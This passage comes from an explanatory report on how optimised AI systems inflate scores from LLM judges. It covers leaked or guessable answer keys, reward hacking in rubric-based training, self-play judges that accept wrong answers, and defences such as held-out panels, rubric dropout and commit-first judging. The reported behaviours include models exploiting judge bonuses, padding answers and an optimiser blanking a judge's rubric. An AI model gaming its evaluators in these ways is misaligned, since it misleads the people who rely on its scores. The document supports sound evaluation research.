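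Humans have not scored the version that had access to the gold nuggets, and scoring it with the same nuggets would not reveal the problem. A report written to answer 15 leaked questions does answer them, so a human assessor working from that list should give it full marks. As with benchmark contamination, the system may not do as well on new requests. Testing this requires new requests, or new nuggets written by people who haven't seen the first set.

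### Answer keys that a model can guess

A system may also guess part of an answer key, as CRUCIBLE did with the question about Bayer's payment to a plaintiff. *Insider Knowledge* simulated the extreme case, in which a system guesses every gold nugget exactly. Real guesses are much less accurate. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched ten human-written questions about the Murchison meteorite with the closest questions from an automatic generator. Only two pairs clearly asked for the same thing, such as where the meteorite fell. The other eight were on related topics, such as its age and composition.

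Related questions can still help, as the Roundup sentence showed, and better guesses seem to earn higher scores. In early RAGTIME results, CRUCIBLE's nugget recall was 0.27 when it ranked its questions by how often they came up, and 0.33 when the classifier picked questions that resembled human ones. For 2026, the organisers planned a task to measure directly how well systems guess the questions. Entrants would submit the questions a report should answer, and assessors would match them to the gold nuggets.

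Answer keys drafted by a language model are probably easier to guess. In the 2025 RAG track, two GPT-4.1 models broke each request into smaller topics, which people then reviewed and edited. Assessors used these topics to judge documents and organise the nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues print both prompts, so a developer could generate similar topics for a new request. Matching the topics exactly would be harder, because the models also saw the search queries used to create each request.

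*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes reversing that order. Experts first mark what matters in anonymised system outputs, and a model then only rewords their notes as questions. This should keep the model's judgments of relevance out of the key. But the paper presents a prototype and does not test whether the resulting keys are harder to guess. Experts who start from systems' outputs may also miss anything that every system left out.

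For rubrics, *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to guessability. It gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a question with its full rubric and asked whether each criterion could be inferred directly from the question alone. The share of "yes" answers is the benchmark's criterion leakage.

| Benchmark | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | 34.10% |
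| ResearchPlanGen-ML | 31.29% |
| ResearchQA | 19.22% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.39% |
| HealthBench | 11.90% |
| PaperGym-Design | 4.97% |
| PaperGym-Innov | 4.71% |
| PaperGym-20k | 3.73% |

The researchers built the last three datasets themselves from scientific papers. They took each question from a paper's goal and background, and its reference answer from the method and experiments. When the question and reference answer come from the same passage, a system can earn marks by rephrasing the question.

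The percentages are only a rough guide to what an optimiser could guess. They may be too high because DeepSeek was given the criteria when it classified them as inferable or not, and an idea can look obvious once it is pointed out. But some criteria that don't follow from the question are still easy to guess, which would make the figures too low. For example, any model familiar with research plans would include a comparison with a baseline, even if the question doesn't suggest one.

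PaperGym's rubrics suggest the second problem is serious. DeepSeek wrote some of the candidate criteria from the question alone, and the researchers then merged these with others based on the answer and kept the ten most important. They don't report how many of the question-only criteria survived. Any that did were guessable, regardless of DeepSeek's later assessment of them, because DeepSeek had produced them without the answer.

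The figures also don't measure how much leakage adds to a score. Other judges preferred models trained on PaperGym's data to models trained on RubricHub's, but the datasets differ in many ways besides leakage. Low leakage didn't prevent reward hacking. After reinforcement learning on the PaperGym rubrics, one model wrote longer plans that matched more criteria, but its win rate against the untrained model on scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%.

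A more direct test for the court summariser would be to have a model predict the rubric without seeing it, as with the answer key earlier, and have a person count how many predictions match.

### Whether a key from another model family resists CRUCIBLE

DoGMaTiQ is an automatic nugget writer from a team that overlaps with CRUCIBLE's. Its developers argue that it can withstand this kind of circularity because it draws its nuggets from documents and uses a different model family from the systems it evaluates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes questions from each retrieved document. The pipeline then merges duplicates and uses a classifier to pick the best 20, much as CRUCIBLE does.

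Li and colleagues used Auto-ARGUE to calculate nugget recall for 59 RAGTIME entries, ten of which were versions of CRUCIBLE running on Llama. They scored every entry with three answer keys, one written by people, one by Claude and one by Llama. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on half.

The Claude key had a tau of 0.734 with the human key, so the two ordered about 87% of pairs the same way. The Llama key had a tau of only 0.319, or about 66% of pairs. The CRUCIBLE entries formed a separate cluster with inflated scores under the Llama key but not under the Claude key.

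This supports using a different model to write the key, but not the claim about documents. The Llama key came from the same pipeline and drew on documents in the same way, yet CRUCIBLE's scores were still inflated, so the change of model made the difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a version of CRUCIBLE running on Claude would probably produce another cluster of outliers. Because DoGMaTiQ's code is public, a developer could also run the pipeline to predict the key.

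Circularity may explain only part of the gap between the two keys. Li and colleagues found that Llama's questions were less tailored to the person making the request, so the Llama key may simply have been worse. They did not report the correlation without the ten CRUCIBLE entries. The nearest check used one entry from each of the 12 teams, which would have excluded most versions of CRUCIBLE. In that check, the Llama key's tau rose to 0.485, while the Claude key's was 0.748. The gap narrowed from 0.415 to 0.263, although 12 entries are too few for a precise estimate.

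The Claude key's advantage was also much smaller when people both wrote the nuggets and did the matching. Both keys had a tau of 0.505 against those fully human rankings. Claude's key still scored higher, 0.383 to 0.287, on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

The test covers only part of what CRUCIBLE can exploit. It changed the model that wrote the answer key, but Auto-ARGUE still matched the nuggets to the reports. It also left out citation support, the score that CRUCIBLE raised by running the judge's own check. None of the RAGTIME entries had seen the gold nuggets. For the court summariser, the result is a reason not to have the model that wrote the training summaries also draft the answer key. That precaution offers no protection once the lawyers' finished key has reached the team.

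## How optimisers learn a judge from its scores alone

An optimiser can exploit a judge without seeing its prompt, by keeping whatever scores well. In the three-arm example, this inflated scores in the score-only arm by 0.5 points, which is the baseline for measuring how much inflation a leak adds.

A selected output may have scored high by luck, in which case its score will probably drop when the judge scores it again. But if the judge consistently overrates that kind of output, the second score will be just as high.

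### Lucky winners

Suppose the court summariser writes 16 equally good summaries of one ruling, and the judge's scores for them vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Chance alone then determines which summary scores highest and is kept. The largest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the kept summary's score will on average be about 1.77 × 0.5 = 0.88 points too high.

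If the candidates differ in quality, the winner deserves part of its lead. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula:

overestimate = m × σ × √(1 − λ)

Here m is the expected maximum (1.77 for 16 candidates), σ is the standard deviation of the judge's errors, and λ is the share of score variation that reflects real differences in quality. If λ is one half, the 0.88 points fall to 0.63.

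A judge's λ can be much lower than its overall correlation with reference labels suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N chooses between. If the labels were exact, λ would be 0.27², or about 7%, and the winning answer's score would be almost as inflated as if all four answers were equally good. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have.

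Luck can also come from the choice of test items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving mathematics problems. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of items. These tasks have known answers, so the scores didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

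When the loop selected on 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 unused items. The gap was 1 to 5 points when the loop selected on 256. With 16 items, two existing prompt optimisers also overstated their gains, GEPA by as much as 26 points and MIPROv2 by as much as 7. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were really better than the version they would replace. In Hu and Tang's model, a loop that draws new items each round still adopts some rewrites by luck, even when all of them are slightly harmful. It records a gain with each adoption while the system gets steadily worse.

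The remedy is to score the starting and final versions on items that played no part in the selection. With 64 such items, the average bias disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Scoring the same summaries again is enough only if the luck came from the judge's run-to-run variation, because if it came from the choice of rulings, the team needs new rulings.

The effect is probably small for the manager who kept the best of 12 versions. If each version's average score has a standard error of 0.1 points, choosing the best adds at most about 0.16 points to its score. The 0.5 points in the three-arm comparison already exclude this kind of luck because they come from rulings that the team did not tune on, but a figure from the tuning log would include it.

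### Errors that survive a second scoring

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in a judge's scores to see whether an optimiser would find them. A clean judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature. The model in training, Qwen3 4B, received only the total score.

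It learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers used the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature to determine when exploitation began. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
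|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Specific words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Specific words | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

The model was slowest to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, so training for quality initially discouraged it. The pattern makes sense, though it comes from only six runs. The errors that an optimiser exploits first may be the ones that tend to accompany good work, which would make early score inflation hard for evaluators to distinguish from improvement.

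Wang and colleagues suspect that in the other two settings the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A leaked prompt may help an optimiser most with errors like these, because it could point the optimiser to something it would not have found by trial and error.

Exploitation also made the model less capable. Training with the clean judge alone raised its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The bonus was large, given that the researchers counted any clean score above 0.5 as a success, but features with low odds ratios still took longer to exploit when the researchers reduced the bonus to 0.3.

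### A self-improving agent

Real judges have errors that nobody planted. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report from September 2026, covers months of automatic prompt optimisation in commercial contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. It reports the boilerplate case mentioned at the start, in which the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% and precision did not change.

The agent in that case flagged problem clauses and explained why, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily, and the optimiser learned this while rewriting the agent's instructions.

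The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Each figure comes from one run, and the compliance test sets had at most 19 cases. No single set of 19 or fewer cases can give both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates probably come from different sets. The optimisation loop also used failing cases and their verdicts, which provide more information than a score alone. But nothing in the record of earlier changes indicated that the judge preferred those terms.

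Some exploitable flaws are in the software that runs the judge. In an early prototype, an optimiser was rewriting a judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to experts' ratings, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was closer to the experts' average than the judge's real ratings had been, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

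The developers tried to improve their code-quality judge over six rounds, comparing its ratings of 54 code directories with reference ratings.

| Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
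| Score caps for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons written before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Rewriting the rubric made almost no difference. The only clear gain came from making the judge write its reasons before its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* explains that a judge has to follow a fixed output order, whereas it can ignore advice in a rubric. In one of the paper's examples, the judge praised the error handling as defensive in code that silently discarded every error, which suggests that it needed more than reminders.

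Even the best version matched barely half of the 54 reference ratings, 39 of which a model had produced. So better rubric wording did little over the six rounds to improve this judge's agreement with those ratings. The paper reports no test of whether an optimiser would find the improved version harder to exploit, and this was a different judge from the one that rewarded the boilerplate.

One advantage of prompt search for an evaluator is that anyone can read the resulting prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* gave GEPA the inputs, responses and rewards from three tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own links. The grader also read the criticism, so the model could score higher by leaving criticisms out.

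The prompts that caused frequent exploitation usually described the exploit in plain words. Deleting those passages lowered the flawed reward and raised the true one. In most of these runs, the optimiser had explicit instructions to look for exploits, so the results don't show how often it would find them without such instructions. Still, the summariser's team should read its tuned instructions for anything that would raise a judge's score without helping a reader.

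### Training against a rubric

Reinforcement learning leaves no such text, so researchers have to compare the training judge with other judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The model saw only the question, and its reward was the weighted share of criteria that the training judge marked as met. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. A held-out reference panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded with the same rubrics.

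Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ all newly credited criteria.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

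According to the panel, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved by the end of medical training against GPT-4o-mini. The true share may be higher, because credit for a criterion counts as undeserved only if all three panel members reject it.

The undeserved credit went in roughly equal shares to answers that met only part of a criterion, answers that left required content for the judge to infer, and answers that covered the right topic without making the specific claim. For example, a court summary that names the parties but not the winner might pass a criterion that requires both. GPT-OSS-120B gave about a seventh as much undeserved credit, with nearly the same mix of errors.

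The panel can't detect faults in the rubric when it grades with that rubric. After medical training against GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding material usually raised the score. No humans compared these answers, so the judges may have penalised length too heavily. Even so, a held-out judge for the summariser should also compare summaries without the rubric.

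The same study found a stopping signal that does not require a second judge. The researchers put the rubric in the trained model's own prompt, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had been falling for some time.

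### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues found a similar split between judges on benchmarks not used in training. They trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On medical questions, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

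Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a question, so their rewards stay comparable. When the criterion for organisation is left out, an answer gains nothing by opening with a neat bulleted summary just to seem well organised.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
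|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, Claude's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. But finding that peak requires the reference judge, which would then no longer count as held out.

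The medical gains could be noise, because nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4B model on medical questions, where 50% dropout averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains are more convincing, because they appeared at all three model sizes and reached 7.0 points.

The same problem affects block dropout, a variant that drops similar criteria together. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six reported comparisons. But the 2.8-point lead comes from the later pair of runs with the 4B medical model. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout led by 1.1 points.

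### Accurate judges are exploited less, but still exploited

A more accurate judge should leave an optimiser less to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026) tested this by training two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. It paired the models with eight judges in 12 combinations. Each judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and classified the final answer as correct or incorrect.

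The study measured how deeply each judge was exploited by comparing its false-positive rate late in training (steps 101 to 150) with its rate at the start:

depth = (late rate − starting rate) ÷ (1 − starting rate)

A depth of 1 means the judge ended up accepting every wrong answer. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded the smaller model, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 26.5% to 86%, a depth of about 0.81.

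Accuracy here is the chance that, before training, the judge rated a random right answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation between accuracy and depth was −0.69, so more accurate judges were generally exploited less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is probably too narrow because the combinations share models and judges.

Accuracy alone would be a poor basis for choosing a judge. With the smaller model, a Llama judge and a Qwen judge had almost identical accuracy (0.842 and 0.844), but their depths were 0.67 and 0.82. The most accurate judge, Qwen 7B, was exploited least, but its false-positive rate on the smaller model's answers still rose from 16% to 47%. A false-positive rate measured before tuning therefore can't be used to correct scores afterwards.

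The exploits looked like ordinary mistakes. In one solution that Qwen 7B accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The Qwen 3B judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller model's solutions to unseen problems to accepting 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

The study also tested the idea that a judge is exploited faster when it is only slightly more capable than the model it grades. In one preplanned comparison, however, the pair with the larger gap reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The study's twelve combinations are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's accuracy. The judges answered without reasoning first and had at most 8 billion parameters, so current judges may be harder to exploit.

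### Prompts tuned on lenient and strict judges

If tuning only exploited one judge's quirks, the gains should disappear under another judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) tested this in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, using open questions from Swiss law exams. They tuned prompts for four models with either a lenient judge, Qwen3 32B, or a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Both judges then scored the tuned prompts on 2,541 questions not used in tuning. The table shows gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

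| Model answering | Tuned on lenient judge: lenient score | Tuned on lenient judge: strict score | Tuned on strict judge: strict score | Tuned on strict judge: lenient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |
| Average | 5.73 | 6.66 | 4.22 | 3.07 |

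All the gains carried over at least in part. For three of the four models, the strict judge scored the prompt tuned on the lenient judge's feedback higher than the one tuned on its own. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to differences in the feedback. The strict judge's feedback led to narrow instructions, some naming particular articles of the Swiss criminal code, while the lenient judge's led to general outlines for legal analysis.

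The study recommends tuning on lenient judges, but its evidence is thin. It used one lenient judge and one strict one, which also differ in size and developer, and it tuned each prompt only once. The optimiser also received feedback on weak answers, so it was not learning from scores alone.

A gain under both judges also doesn't prove that the answers improved, because some errors can raise scores even from judges that weren't used in the optimisation. The researchers read the answers to ten of the questions with the largest gains and found the new ones more methodical. The new answers were also all longer. If both judges score longer answers higher, the added length would raise scores under both, just as better legal reasoning would.

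*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) has slightly better evidence of a real gain. Its improvement persisted under a judge from another model family. In a small check with one human annotator, that judge agreed with the annotator at least as well as the original judge did. But when the optimiser received only numerical scores, its gains largely failed to transfer. The court summariser's score-only arm also receives no written feedback, so its real improvement may be smaller than that from the company's usual tuning.

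## Choosing judges for the final evaluation

After tuning, the court summariser's team needs a score it can report. The training judge's score is unsuitable because the optimiser spent four months adjusting the system to raise it. The team could give that judge a new prompt, switch to another model, combine several models, or have the judge work out its own answer before grading the system's.

| Final judge | Exposure it removes | Exposure it leaves |
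|---|---|---|
| Training judge with a new prompt | Text fitted to the old prompt's wording | The model's training data, and the errors the optimiser has learned to exploit |
| Another model from the same family | Errors found only in the training judge | Preference for the family's text, and errors the family shares |
| A model from another family | Most of the family preference | Errors common to many language models |
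| A panel from several families | Quirks of any one judge | Errors the whole panel shares |
| A commit-first judge | The influence of a convincing answer on the verdict | The judge's own mistakes about the task |

None of these options repairs a leaked answer key.

### A self-play experiment

*More Convincing, Not More Correct*, from July 2026, tested most of these options on the same outputs. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without a reference solution. Its verdicts supplied the pairs for preference training. Correct answers were counted using an answer key hidden from the judge.

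After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 71.6%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The figures after training are averages over three runs. The wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was still wrong. In a control that rewarded right answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

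The judge's error rates explain the size of that gap. Subtracting p, the share of answers that are right, from both sides of the earlier pass-rate formula gives

gap = false-positive rate × (1 − p) − (1 − sensitivity) × p.

The first term is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are right but rejected. By the end of the first of the three runs, the judge was accepting 90.6% of wrong answers and 96.5% of right ones. With p at about 0.20, the gap is 0.906 × 0.80 − 0.035 × 0.20 = 0.72.

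The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − p. A judge can overrate a system with 20% accuracy by up to 80 points, but a system with 90% accuracy by at most 10. Accuracy was low in this experiment because the model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. On a related set of problems where it could reason, it started at 83.6% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was only 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so a small gap doesn't show that a judge can spot errors.

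Self-play doesn't always inflate scores either. Gemma 3 12B's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs of the same process, but didn't rise in the other two.

### The training judge with a new prompt

A new prompt did little to help the Qwen judge. The researcher told it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if it was unsure. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 89% under the original prompt.

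Rewording a prompt may simply make a judge stricter or more lenient. When a Llama judge graded programs, one wording made it reject every wrong program but also 90% of the right ones. Another made it accept 97% of the right programs and 92% of the wrong ones. Neither version could tell right programs from wrong ones, yet a team that tried only the first might have concluded that the judge was hard to fool.

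### Another model

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also tested the Qwen model's answers on judges that played no part in its training. The table shows results from the first run, the mildest of the three.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
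| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The larger Qwen models were harder to fool than the training judge, but self-play raised their false-positive rates by about as much as it raised the training judge's. If the summariser's team used a larger model from the same family, the results would also still include the family preference measured earlier, which in most cases added 3 to 8 points to the win rate.

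Switching to a judge from another model family had mixed results. Gemma ended up accepting slightly more wrong answers than the training judge. Llama's false-positive rate rose by only 9 points, but it also rejected more right answers, with sensitivity falling from 75% to 65%, so it became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* found less transfer between families when Llama 3.2 3B graded wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Answers tuned on the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, with depths (shares of the possible rise in false-positive rate) of 0.05 for one trained model and −0.18 for the other. Answers tuned on the two larger Qwen judges had depths of 0.07 to 0.36.

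These results conflict less with the self-play study than they seem to. On the same measure, the Llama judge in the table has a depth of 0.17 and Gemma has a depth of 0.65. The protection gained by using a judge from another family seems to depend on the family, and the team can't assume that a different developer's model will have unrelated weaknesses.

A judge's cost matters less in a final evaluation than in training. The reference judge that Yang and colleagues used cost 20 times as much as their training judge. It was too expensive for grading every answer during training but affordable for grading a test set at intervals.

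### Judges without the rubric

The final judge doesn't have to use the training rubric either. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026), for example, Bansal, Amer and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Part of the model's reward came from a judge that scored each query on a four-part rubric, which the researchers drew from experts' comments on about 100 examples. The rest depended on whether the search found the answer.

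For the final evaluation, a separate model wrote an answer from the search results. Two judges not used in training, OpenCompass and Mistral 7B, then rated the answer from 1 to 10. They saw the question and a reference answer but no rubric, and their prompt asked for an overall judgement.

When training used the top three search results, adding the rubric to the reward raised the average rating from 7.43 to as much as 7.55, and both judges' averages rose. The share of questions with the answer in the top three search results, which doesn't depend on a judge, also rose, from 71.9% to 74.0%.

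These judges would have been hard for the rewriter to exploit because they never saw its queries. Wording that merely satisfied the rubric could raise their ratings only by leading to a better answer. But the gain was small, and no humans rated the final answers.

The paper also presents the two judges as independent, citing disagreement on about 12% of items, but the 12% is the average standard deviation between their ratings. Mistral's average rating was 8.5 and OpenCompass's was 6.4, and a constant difference of that size would produce nearly 11% by itself. The figure is therefore weak evidence about whether the two judges make the same mistakes.

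Removing the rubric can also reverse a result. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the same three judges preferred the trained medical model when they had the rubric and the untrained one when they didn't. Training against a more accurate judge reduced the decline in quality but didn't prevent it. On a seven-point scale, rubric-free ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B.

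A rubric-free judge has its own biases, such as a preference for shorter or longer answers, so its score shouldn't replace the rubric-based one. If the two scores rank the summarisers differently, the team should have people read the summaries before claiming an improvement.

### Panels

A panel reduces the effect of a quirk that only one judge has, but it does much less about mistakes the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people was the answer key.

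The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For n judges with an average correlation r, the effective number of independent votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Averaging the nine judges leaves as much random error as averaging about two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this effective number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

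All nine judges agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs, but they were wrong on 9.1% of these. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the pairs they agreed on.

The usual ways of making a panel more diverse did not help. Keeping only the best judge from each family and asking the judges to reason step by step each lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9. Rewording the prompt made no difference. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The best single judge beat the panel on three of four datasets, but identifying that judge required the answer key.

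Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But that can't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.7 on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed and 2.0 on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses.

These judges were grading text that nobody had tuned to fool them. Optimisation makes a shared weakness more harmful. Suppose half of a system's wrong answers are obvious and half are convincing, and each of three judges accepts 20% of the obvious ones and 80% of the convincing ones. Each judge then has a false-positive rate of 50%. If their mistakes are independent within each half, all three accept 0.2³ = 0.8% of the obvious answers and 0.8³ = 51.2% of the convincing ones. That averages 26%, compared with 0.5³ = 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated across all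 the wrong answers. If optimisation makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel's false-positive rate rises to 51.2%.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* proves a general version of this. It assumes that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent. Under these assumptions, a panel that requires unanimity accepts at least as many wrong answers as fully independent judges with the same error rates would. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because making wrong answers more plausible can't lower its false-positive rate either.

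Before self-play, the three-family panel accepted 44% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have accepted 24%. After self-play, the panel accepted 55% in the first run. Independent judges would still have accepted 47%, because by then each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own.

Over all three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after self-play. Using the averages in the pass-rate formula, a team that chose this panel for its final evaluation would have reported a pass rate of about 50% before self-play and 67% after, a gain of 17 points with no improvement in accuracy. The training judge showed a gain of 22 points, so switching to the panel would have removed only about a quarter of the inflation.

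Training against the panel raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41.2% to 73.3%, while accuracy did not change. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3 14B, which played no part in this training, rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3 14B is not a very independent check, because the system and one of the three panel judges are also Qwen models. An unrelated judge might have accepted fewer wrong answers. Still, a team that wants a panel for its final evaluation should keep every member out of tuning.

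### Commit-first judging

The judges described so far all start from the system's answer and decide whether it looks right. A commit-first judge settles on its own answer before using the system's, and accepts the system's answer only if the two match. The solution mentioned earlier added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge that had already written down 41 would have rejected it, however convincing the other steps were.

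When the Qwen3 4B judge was told to solve the problem but not made to commit to an answer, its false-positive rate was 0.719. Requiring it to write "My answer:" and a result before comparing cut the rate to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in the 128-problem sample. The judge could see the system's answer in both cases. When the researcher hid that answer completely, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones on the full test set. A Llama judge improved similarly, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

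There is a simple reason why this works. If the judge's answer really is independent of the system's, a wrong answer gets through only when the judge makes the same mistake. Therefore,

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the system gets wrong.

The Qwen judge solved 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. But the limit depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the system gets wrong, and those may be hard for a related judge too. If the judge solves 93% of all problems but only 70% of the ones the system fails, the limit is 30%. A commit-first judge should therefore still come from another model family if possible. It is also safer to have it answer in a separate call, before the system's answer is in its prompt.

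The experiment was unusually well suited to having the judge solve problems for itself. The system and its judge began as the same model, but the system had to answer without reasoning and got only 20% right, while the judge could solve nearly all the problems. In many real evaluations, the judge is no better at the task than the system. In the Gemma runs, the judge that solved problems for itself could also reason and write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256. Some of the improvement may therefore come from letting the judge reason and write more.

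Commit-first judging also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the system's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Matching is straightforward when the answer is a number, but with free text it can reject good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) had judges compare 624 answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A judge's own answer would probably be incomplete in the same way, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely, while a match is good evidence that the answer is right.

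### When the judge's own answer is wrong

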